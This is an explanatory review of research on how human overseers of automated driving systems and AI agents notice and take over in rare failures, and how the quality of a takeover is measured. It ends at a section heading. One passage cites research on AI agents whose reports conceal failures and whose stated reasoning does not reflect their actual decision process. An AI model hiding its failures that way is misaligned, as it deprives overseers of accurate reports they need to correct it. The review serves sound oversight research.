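# How well human overseers of AI systems intervene in rare critical cases, and what predicts it

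## What does it mean for a human overseer to take over from an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The overseer might sit in the driver's seat of a self-driving test car, check scans that software has already read, or review code from an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks in many steps with little human direction. During routine oversight the system performs acceptably, and the overseer monitors, reviews and approves its work. A critical case is the rare event in which the system fails and serious harm follows unless the overseer intervenes. Lawmakers rely on overseers in such cases, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to address risks that remain after technical safeguards, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. By their own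 definition, oversight is judged by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a year of careful monitoring counts for little if the overseer fails to act in a critical case.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to monitor the road and take control in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

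The driving system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second after detecting an imminent collision and to rely on the operator instead. The alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

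Little in the operator's record suggested this outcome. She had completed at least three weeks of training, in a programme that included closed-course exercises with motorised pedestrian dummies. She had covered the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been reprimanded, and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

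Her routine work may have held some warning. On the first lap of the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and the car drove on without incident. Over the whole trip, she was looking at the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. A camera inside the car recorded this, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of her before the crash, and the reward was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The 73 trips therefore revealed little about the trip that ended in the crash, partly because apparently nobody had checked where she was looking. One crash cannot show whether better measures of routine oversight would generally predict such failures.

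### The steps of a takeover

Taking over from an AI system means noticing a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and stabilising the situation afterwards. These steps overlap in practice, and researchers divide them differently. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) divides a driver's takeover into two phases, a preparation phase (getting the hands back on the wheel, for example) and a phase of manual intervention and stabilisation. The finer division is useful because a takeover can fail at any of the five steps.

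The operator in Tempe failed to notice the problem because they were looking elsewhere, but a system can also mask a fault. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described automatic controls in industrial plants that compensate for a growing fault, so operators see no trend on their displays until the fault is beyond control.

*Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* splits understanding into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending the situation and projecting how it will develop. This takes several seconds. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct where the cars had been. Their grasp of how many cars were around them improved with longer videos and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds.

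Overseers can also see a hazard without understanding it. In the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, until the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object. Reminders to keep watching and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. The drivers who crashed apparently did not realize that the car would not deal with the obstacle by itself.

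Lu tested decisions in a second video study, in which 32 people chose between leaving the automation alone, evading left, evading right and braking. In scenes where the car ahead slowed to a standstill, people who had watched for nine seconds chose correctly 75 percent of the time. They were at a screen with nothing else to do, so a driver who has just put down a book may well do worse.

An overseer can act too late, as in Tempe, or too early. Lu cites driving research in which people grabbed the wheel quickly while their awareness of the traffic was still impaired, so a fast reaction is weak evidence of a good takeover.

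Stabilising is the step observers most easily forget. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators moving a plant to a new output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved there smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. Cars pose a similar problem. The NTSB also lists an earlier incident in which the operator of an Uber test vehicle took control to avoid an oncoming car that had entered the lane, steered away, and struck a parked car. Whether that was a bad takeover or a decent one in a difficult situation depends on how one measures quality.

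### Announced and silent failures

Some systems detect that they are reaching a limit and issue a takeover request, a signal for the human to take control. In the simulated car used in *Highly automated driving*, the request was a visual alert and an audio prompt, after which drivers had eight seconds to respond. It is hard to decide how much time to give drivers because the time people need varies so much. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), focuses on this difficulty.

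In a silent failure, the overseer receives no request to take over. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for any failure without an explicit alert to the driver. The system may have malfunctioned, reached a limit it has no model of, or misclassified an object, as in Tempe. The overseer then has to notice the need to take over unaided. On a single trip, the Tempe operator handled an announced disengagement in three seconds but missed the silent failure.

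Pipkorn reports a similar contrast across two test-track experiments. When drivers supervised an assisted car and met a hazard without any prompt, a third of them responded late or not at all and crashed, whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. When a more capable system issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view, every driver resumed control and nobody crashed. The whole difference cannot be attributed to the request, because the experiments used different systems and gave drivers different duties. The request also gave drivers a head start before the hazard was visible. The unprompted event closely matches the one in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, so it is safer to treat the crash rates for these two events as one finding.

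Even with alarms, someone must notice when the alarm itself has stopped working. Bainbridge advised designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but AI agents can hide their failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on agents whose reports conceal failures and whose stated reasoning does not reflect what drove their actions. An overseer of such an agent gets no warning and, worse, a written assurance that all went well.

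### Takeovers in seconds and takeovers in hours

A driver has a few seconds to complete all five steps, while a developer who reviews an agent's code may have an afternoon. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight is meant to cover both time-critical and slower, deliberative work, and the same steps apply. The developer has to notice that a change is wrong, work out what it does to the rest of the program, decide whether to correct it, reject it or stop the agent, carry out that decision, and then repair whatever the faulty code has already affected.

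For the developer, by contrast, the pressure comes mostly from volume, because agents produce intermediate steps and output faster than people can meaningfully review them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite work on experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time on most days, but in a critical case they mean that the developer never takes over, however many hours were available. The developer may also suddenly have very little time to intervene, because an agent with the right permissions can delete files or move money before anyone reads the log.

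Some results from driving therefore apply to other kinds of oversight better than others. Figures such as Lu's 7 to 12 seconds are specific to traffic and do not apply directly to code review. Findings about noticing problems, and about people who look at a problem without realizing they must act, are more likely to generalize, though only experiments on overseers of AI agents can confirm this.

Bainbridge argued that if a process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it fails within seconds and without earlier signs, the response has to be automatic. She concluded that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response exists and failure would be unacceptable.

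### Bainbridge's argument

That advice comes from a short paper by Bainbridge that still shapes the field. She wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, and began with the designer who regards people as unreliable and wants to remove them. Such a designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which are an arbitrary collection of hard cases.

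Automation then takes away the practice that those hard cases demand. Manual skills, especially fine timing, fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. An operator who has spent years monitoring may effectively be a beginner again. Yet operators have to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need to be more skilled and less burdened than average at that moment. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day relied on skills from their earlier manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have. Mitchell and colleagues similarly worry that people who learn a task with an AI agent from the beginning may never acquire the expertise to check it.

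Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Judging the system's decisions is difficult too, because companies install automatic systems that decide better or faster than the people asked to check them. The overseer can judge only whether the results look acceptable overall, and even that takes expertise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. Better systems need fewer interventions, so overseers gain less experience from them, which led Bainbridge to suggest that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training overseers.

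Bainbridge's 1983 argument draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how much performance suffers or how fast. Strauch argued in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that accidents and research since 1983 had borne out her concerns. Strauch had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and accident files are a selective source because they rarely include overseers who took over successfully. Experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

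### Counting errors and comparing people

An overseer can let a real problem through, which is called a miss, or intervene when nothing is wrong, which is called a false alarm. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Uber's one-second delay reduced the software's false alarms but made braking slower in a real emergency.

How much each error matters depends on prevalence, the share of cases that contain a problem. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 actions by an agent, and 10 of them (0.1 percent) are harmful. The overseer catches 8 of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 percent of the harmless ones.

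| | Overseer stops it | Overseer approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10) | 8 | 2 (misses) |
| Harmless (9,990) | about 100 (false alarms) | about 9,890 |

Only about one in thirteen of this overseer's interventions is justified, which makes them look too quick to intervene. They are right in 99.0 percent of all cases, while someone who approves everything unread is right in 99.9 percent and stops no harm. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless as a measure of an overseer when problems are rare.

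To test whether performance in routine oversight predicts performance in critical cases, researchers score the same people on both and compute a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line; at 0, they have no linear relationship; below 0, people with high scores on one tend to have low scores on the other. Values between 0 and 1 are easy to overrate. If both scores follow bell curves and *r* is 0.3, an overseer in the better half on routine work has about a 60 percent chance of being in the better half on critical cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. At 0.7, the chance is about 75 percent. The coefficient doesn't measure how well the group performs overall, so it can be high even when everybody misses most of the problems.

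A correlation across overseers can run in the opposite direction from the correlation within one overseer over time. Suppose a firm puts its best overseers on the night shift. The more tired overseers then catch more problems than their colleagues because they are more skilled, yet each of them may catch fewer when tired than when rested. To decide whom to hire, the firm needs to compare overseers with each other, but to decide when someone should take a break, it needs to compare that person's performance across occasions.

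Mole and colleagues estimated both kinds of variation for silent failures. Drivers in a simulator supervised a car on a bend and pulled a paddle to take over when it began to drift. The study measured how much time was left before the car would have crossed the edge of the lane. For failures of a given severity, about 61 percent of the variation in that time came from the same driver responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35 percent came from differences between drivers. The sample was small. The drivers also knew what to expect, unlike the Tempe operator, because the car drifted to some degree on every trial. If the split is similar for rare failures, a single takeover is poor evidence of how well that person usually takes over.

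## How is the quality of a takeover measured?

Mole and colleagues used the time left before the car leaves its lane, which is one of many measures. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, counted 38 indicators of takeover performance in the driving literature, from steering angle to heart rate, and found no accepted standard. This makes studies hard to compare, because the same person can do well on one indicator and badly on another.

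### Measures for each step

The basic measure of noticing is the detection rate, the share of critical cases in which the overseer notices the problem. Experimenters usually infer noticing from an action, such as braking, so someone who sees the problem and does nothing counts as having missed it. The drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* who crashed while looking at the object would count as misses. An eye tracker can distinguish them, at least roughly, from drivers who never looked.

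The usual measure of speed is takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate action. Studies define that action differently. In the simulator experiment in *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), the driver had to turn the wheel by 2 degrees or push the brake pedal 10 percent of the way down, because smaller movements only steady the car. In *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), takeover time ended when the driver started to press the brake. Liang cites a review of 129 studies in which takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of that spread may come from differences in definition.

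In a silent failure, the driver gets no takeover request from which to measure reaction time. Experimenters can measure from the start of the fault because they introduce it, but on a real road nobody knows exactly when the fault began. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, therefore measured from the moment the assistance system switched off. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before that moment, which would make the reaction time negative.

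Researchers can score a driver's decision only if they have defined the right one in advance. In Gold and colleagues' scenario, an accident blocked the right lane of a three-lane motorway and the middle lane was free, so a driver could brake to a stop or move left. Two of the drivers who had five seconds' warning swerved right onto the hard shoulder instead.

Most driving measures describe how well the driver controls the car after taking over. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the object ahead if both kept their current speed. Minimum time to collision is the lowest value reached during a takeover, and zero means a crash. Peak acceleration is the hardest braking or sideways swerve, and researchers generally read high values as a sign of hectic driving. Lane deviation is how far the car strays from its place in the lane. None of these measures has an obvious cutoff between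 a good takeover and a bad one. Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018), in *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, list proposed danger thresholds for time to collision that range from 1 to 4 seconds, and point out that drivers often cross such thresholds when nothing is wrong.

For an overseer of an AI agent, the nearest equivalents to a driver's lane keeping are whether the correction fixes the fault without breaking something else and how much of the earlier damage the overseer undoes.

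The final outcome, such as a collision, matters most, but it is a crude measure because it depends partly on luck. In a study by Gold and colleagues, only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, but the others avoided a collision because the experimenters had left the middle lane empty.

False alarms are the measure that takeover experiments most often leave out. If every event in an experiment is a real failure, the only way to intervene wrongly is to intervene early, and researchers tend to exclude early interventions from the data. For example, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) discarded 16 of 513 takeovers because the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switches modes. That is reasonable if the question is how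 people respond to requests, but a very nervous driver who often takes control unnecessarily could score very well in such a study.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Gold and colleagues warned distracted drivers of an accident ahead either five or seven seconds in advance. The five-second group first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and the seven-second group after 3.10 seconds, so the five-second group did better on takeover time. But three of its 15 drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder, and the group checked mirrors and blind spots less. It also had less time left before reaching the accident when it began to brake, about 2.9 seconds compared with 3.9 for the seven-second group.

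The evidence on how roughly the two groups drove is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Peak acceleration averaged 6.81 metres per second squared with five seconds' warning and 5.67 with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 15 and 13. The contrast was clearer with 13 people who drove the same road by hand, with no warning sound. They responded in roughly half the time and with a third to a half of the peak acceleration. Speed and quality went together for these drivers, who already knew what was around them, but a fast response is suspect when the person has had no time to take in the surroundings.

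An invented example shows how the measures can conflict. Two drivers are travelling at 120 km/h, each with another car 50 metres behind, when their cars request a takeover seven seconds from a stationary obstacle. Driver A brakes 1.5 seconds after the request at 9 m/s², close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. Driver B checks the road and mirrors first, and brakes 3 seconds after the request at 5 m/s². In both cases, the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s².

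| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Minimum time to collision with the obstacle | 5.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Distance left to the obstacle after stopping | 122 m | 22 m |
| Peak deceleration | 9 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Car behind | hits driver A at about 70 km/h | stops 18 m short |

Driver A takes over sooner and has a longer minimum time to collision, which many studies treat as a measure of safety, but is then hit from behind. Liang cites a similar objection to this measure, that drivers often achieve a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly. Peak deceleration ranks the drivers correctly here, but it would rank them incorrectly if the obstacle were so close that only full braking could avoid it.

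### Ratings by trained observers

Because single measures mislead in this way, some researchers combine them. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists two composite scores, the Takeover Performance Score and the Takeover Performance Index, alongside a third approach that relies on human judgement. This is the Take-Over Controllability Rating, which Naujoks and colleagues adapted from a method for assessing drivers impaired by drugs. Trained raters watch a video of the takeover and work down from the worst possibility:

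- A collision, a car off the road or a loss of control scores 10.
- A dangerous situation, such as a near-crash, scores 7 to 9.
- A driving error, such as braking too late or crossing a lane marking, scores 4 to 6.
- A minor imprecision, such as taking the wheel with one hand, scores 2 or 3.
- A takeover without any of these scores 1.

Training raters takes about three hours, plus roughly two more for practice ratings and discussion. Naujoks and colleagues measured agreement between raters with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. After the scale was revised, two raters reached 0.88, but they had already rated the same 45 clips once. Three new raters, working on new clips of 66 drivers, reached 0.67, which is a fairer figure and a decent one. Their scores differed by more than three points in 6 of the 66 cases.

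The rating covers the driver, the car and the situation together. If the takeover request comes so late that the driver has to make an emergency stop, the raters still code the hard braking as an error. This is sensible for a manufacturer who wants to know whether a system is safe to sell. But overseers can only be compared with each other if they all face the same event, because otherwise those who face harder events will look less skilled. *Quantifying Take-Over Quality*, a thesis based on 25 drivers in a simulator, makes the same criticism of minimum time to collision and peak sideways acceleration, which don't account for how hard the situation was. It proposes comparing each driver's path with the best path a computer can find for that scenario.

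### How far the measures agree

Naujoks and colleagues compared the raters' scores for the 66 drivers with measurements from the simulator. After 50 minutes of automated driving, each driver faced the same accident in their lane, seven seconds ahead. Since 10 is the worst rating, a positive correlation means that higher simulator measurements went with worse ratings.

| Measurement | Correlation with the rating |
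|---|---|
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.67 |
| Peak speed of turning the wheel | 0.34 |
| Time to first braking | 0.33 |
| Time to first hand on the wheel | 0.22 |
| Time to first steering | −0.13 |

The last two are too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Drivers who braked late got somewhat worse ratings, but how soon a driver steered was almost unrelated to the rating. The strong result for sideways acceleration is partly built in, because raters using the scale are instructed to mark down jerky steering. The paper also seems to contain a misprint. It gives the same correlation, 0.274, for peak acceleration along the road and for the first touch on the brake, but with different levels of significance, so at least one figure must be wrong.

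A measure can also match the raters' judgments of who did better without showing how well the group did. *Rating of Take-Over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving Using an Expert-Rating System* (2019) reports that takeovers in the same experiment were poor whether drivers had been doing a quiz or a monotonous task meant to make them sleepy.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues had 57 drivers take over in nine scenarios each, scored the 466 usable takeovers on reaction time, the drivers' own ratings and the driving data, and tested what predicted each score. Drivers with a better grasp of the traffic responded faster, while the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeded the demands of the moment. This suggests that speed and quality don't reflect a single underlying skill, since the same things should then predict both about equally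 well. They also cite earlier work in which drivers' opinions of their own takeovers did not match the paths they drove, which is one reason to measure separately how well overseers feel they are doing, what they do, and what it achieves.

All this evidence comes from driving, mostly from events that last a few seconds, so the correlations don't directly apply to someone who reviews an agent's work over an afternoon. But it is probably still true in such jobs that a reviewer's speed should not be used as a measure of the review's quality unless someone has checked that the two are correlated in that job.

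### Replaying a run with and without the intervention

None of these measures shows what would have happened if the overseer had done nothing. For AI agents that work on computers, researchers can find out by running the same case twice. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* with agents that handled refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. A supervisor watched a recorded run. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, it either let the action proceed or replaced it with one other action. It could intervene only once per run and did not know whether the run would end well.

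After an intervention, the software restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the supervisor's action, and let the same agent finish alone. It did this five times, because agents do not behave identically on each attempt. Then it restored the same state again, carried out the agent's original action, and let the agent finish another five times. The value of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates:

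value = (successes with the intervention ÷ 5) − (successes without it ÷ 5)

The second set of runs is necessary because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without the comparison, a useless intervention could have appeared to fix that share of failures.

One failed run, in which a customer never got a proper e-mail about compensation, shows how the scoring works. The models saw the whole run afterwards and knew that it had failed. Several of them replaced the faulty e-mail. The agent then succeeded in five attempts out of five, compared with one in five without the change, so this correction scored +80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five attempts without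 the change, so this correction scored −60 points. A reviewer who only checked whether the model had found roughly the right place would have given this correction most of the credit.

In the live test, five supervisors watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. Each supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so counting interventions would barely distinguish them, but the average value of those interventions ranged from 30.6 to 45.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the lowest value, intervened in every failing run, but often early and only to make the agent read a document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were so few runs, and only 3 of the 10 pairwise differences remained significant after statistical correction.

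The method also penalizes false alarms. Canale and Soulis deducted five points for every intervention, including those on runs that would have succeeded, and GPT-6.1 Sol still came out 18.1 points ahead per run. But 71 percent of the runs in this test were failing. If only 1 percent were failing and the supervisor still intervened in 12 percent of the good runs, as it did here, interrupting good runs would lose about twice as many points as intervening in failing runs would save. The exact ratio depends on the five-point penalty, which is arbitrary.

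Canale and Soulis tested only AI models as supervisors, so their results are not evidence about human overseers. Their method requires an environment that software can restore exactly and an automatic check of whether the task succeeded. A study of human overseers could use the same setup. Each person would have to watch a run only once, because the software reruns the agent and not the overseer.

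Testing human overseers would raise other difficulties. They want to pause, ask questions and type instructions, whereas the supervisors in this test could change only one action. Researchers would have to either impose the same limit, which would make the job artificial, or record each person's instructions and give them to the agent in every rerun. People also get tired, and a single run contained 17 decision points on average. Finally, the method needs a copy of the workplace, because real actions such as sending an e-mail can't be undone before each rerun.

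### What simulators, laboratory tasks, field logs and accident reports can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | How different people handle the same dangerous event, crashes included | Whether they would behave the same way in real danger |
| Laboratory tasks | Small differences in detection and speed over many trials | How people regain control, if the response is a key press |
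| Field logs | What people do on ordinary days, in large numbers | Whether a takeover was necessary, or how often people failed to take over |
| Accident reports | How a real failure unfolded, second by second | How often overseers succeed in similar cases |

Most of the evidence on takeovers comes from simulators, because they let experimenters repeat a near-fatal event exactly. Their physical measurements should be treated with caution. Gold and colleagues, for example, warn that their simulated accelerations may differ from real ones. How people rank against each other is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

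Wang and Zhou's field logs have the opposite strengths. They contain 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. Reviewers had to remove takeovers made for turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206 that were responses to the situation. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before.

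The gap was already shrinking when the drivers took over, and brakes take time to have an effect, so a lower time to collision after the switch does not show that the drivers made things worse. In the takeovers with braking, time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on average. Finding out whether the system would have done better would require replaying the same seconds without the driver, which is impossible on a real road. The logs also start from takeovers, so they may not include drivers who should have intervened and never did.

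Accident reports cover those drivers. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe operator's glances and steering to a fraction of a second, in a crash that no experimenter could ethically stage.

### The first failure and the ones after it

A participant who has never seen the system fail is in much the same position as an overseer at work, but after one failure the participant knows that another may come. Zhang and colleagues observed this change in a study where a simulated car alerted drivers to monitor the road as it approached zebra crossings. At some crossings, pedestrians then stepped out and the car requested a takeover. After one takeover, more drivers moved their hands and feet towards the controls at the next alert. By the third alert, all four drivers who had already taken over twice had a foot ready, compared with none of the four who had never taken over. These groups are tiny, but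 drivers also performed better in their second takeover than in their first.

In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, 85 people monitoring automated aircraft functions reacted more slowly to a failure that followed another than to the initial one. This may be compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding, because their drivers had time to settle down between events, whereas an operator still dealing with one failure has little attention left for the next.

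Randomising the timing of events does not stop participants from expecting them. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) varied the order and spacing of events, but participants evidently still expected failures, which are much rarer on real roads. The *PADA-AD Test*, a standardised takeover test, shows the obstacle on the screen only at the moment of the request, so participants cannot spot it early, but they can still be waiting for it.

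The cleanest solution is to give each person only one failure, as Gold and colleagues did. This is expensive and yields one score per person, which is enough to compare groups but not individuals. Repeating the event gives more data, but people then expect it. Liang, Kästle and colleagues' drivers each took over nine times, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the session began. Their results describe how well people carry out a takeover they are waiting for, and may be a poor guide to how someone would respond after watching a system work for a year.

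The order of events within an experiment can distort the results. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), the researchers did not fully randomise the order of the hazards, and they acknowledge that an early, ambiguous hazard may have put participants on their guard. This could partly explain why participants responded faster and more steadily in the later crash events. Averaging over all events would hide such an effect, so researchers should report the first failure each participant encounters separately from the rest.

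## How well do people take over when automation fails?

People usually take over successfully when the system warns them several seconds ahead. They are much less reliable when they have to notice the failure themselves, and in laboratory tasks they tend to recover worse when the system had been doing more of the work. Most of this evidence comes from continuous control tasks, such as keeping an aircraft, a car or an industrial plant within safe limits.

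### Monitoring a system that behaves consistently

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's accuracy stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant accuracy were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

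Parasuraman and his co-authors called this complacency, which suggests that people trust a good system too much. Consistency may matter as much as accuracy, though, because the constant condition included routines whose accuracy was always poor. Participants who only had to monitor detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's accuracy varied. The decline therefore seems to come from how people divide their attention. They check less often on a task that looks unchanged and spend the time on tasks they have to do themselves.

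An overseer who answers e-mail while an AI agent works is in a similar position, although the failures in these experiments were frequent.

### Out of the loop

Researchers call people "out of the loop" when they watch a system control something instead of controlling it themselves. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four consequences: people miss changes, trust the system too much, lose their manual skills, and lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

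Kaber and Endsley illustrate the problem with two aviation cases. In one, a Boeing 747's autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine until it no longer could. The pilot did not know about the engine, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before recovering. In the other, the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off from Detroit in 1987 with the wing flaps wrongly set. The warning system they relied on had failed silently, and they had not checked by hand. Only one person on board survived.

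A laboratory task can separate lost awareness from lost skill, which accidents like these can't. People who navigated with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, took longer to decide once it failed. The slowdown was associated with poor situation awareness, and people who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Nobody loses a skill in a single laboratory session, so it's more likely that people slowed down because they had been passively reading the program's answers instead of working out their own.

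Giving people less of a task to do does not always improve performance, even while the automation works. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, and tested ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer. Students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer only carried it out. They did worse when the computer also helped to generate strategies, perhaps because considering its suggestions was extra work.

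### More automation, worse recovery

Automation can gather information, interpret it, choose an action and carry it out. The degree of automation rises with how many of these steps the system covers and how much of each step it does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms as an example: an alarm that identifies a specific problem is more automated than a general warning light, and one that also advises the operator how to respond is more automated still.

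A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, found that overall, more automation improves performance while the system works but worsens it when the system fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

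| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree. Like *r*, it runs from −1 to 1, and it is 1 if the more automated system always had the higher score. Return-to-manual performance is how well people do the task by hand after the automation fails completely.

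These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size. A τ of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34 percent worse, and it would be the same whether a failure slowed them by half a second or by ten seconds. The meta-analysis also counted two systems as tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference, so small experiments could easily contribute a τ of zero.

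Results varied a lot between experiments. Of the nine that measured how well people performed after returning to manual control, five found that performance got worse with more automation, three found essentially no relationship and one found a modest improvement. Five experiments found that situation awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found a gain. Two experiments even found that workload rose with automation.

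The meta-analysis also reports a much larger figure, from six experiments comparing systems that only supplied or interpreted information with systems that also chose actions. The average τ for return-to-manual performance was −0.90. That average appears to come from only two of the six experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1, because the other four did not report return-to-manual performance. It is a good reason to suspect that having the system choose actions matters, but not a precise estimate of how much.

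A plausible explanation for such a boundary is that people who choose the next action have to know the current state of the system, whereas people who only approve an action can get by knowing less about it. AI agents that choose and carry out their own actions are on the riskier side of the boundary.

### Do the results hold for experts?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. With more automation, they performed no worse when it failed, their workload did not fall, and their situation awareness improved.

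Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated failure was the wrong kind to test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives bad advice. A valve did not close, but the software guiding the crews kept working. Software that helps people handle a faulty valve should not be expected to make them worse at it.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. With eight crews in each order of conditions, it may also have been too small to detect one. The crews did rate themselves as more out of the loop with more automation.

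*The Harder They Fall* (2020) answers these objections and keeps the sceptical conclusion. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody should expect a simple laboratory task to predict performance in a control room.

The objection about the valve seems to settle that the nuclear experiment doesn't refute the effect. But the objection isn't evidence that the effect exists among experts. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they describe the question as open. Like the participants in the meta-analysis, an overseer of an AI agent has to take over when the automation itself fails, but the overseer may be closer to the nuclear crews in experience and in the complexity of the job.

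### Takeovers with a warning

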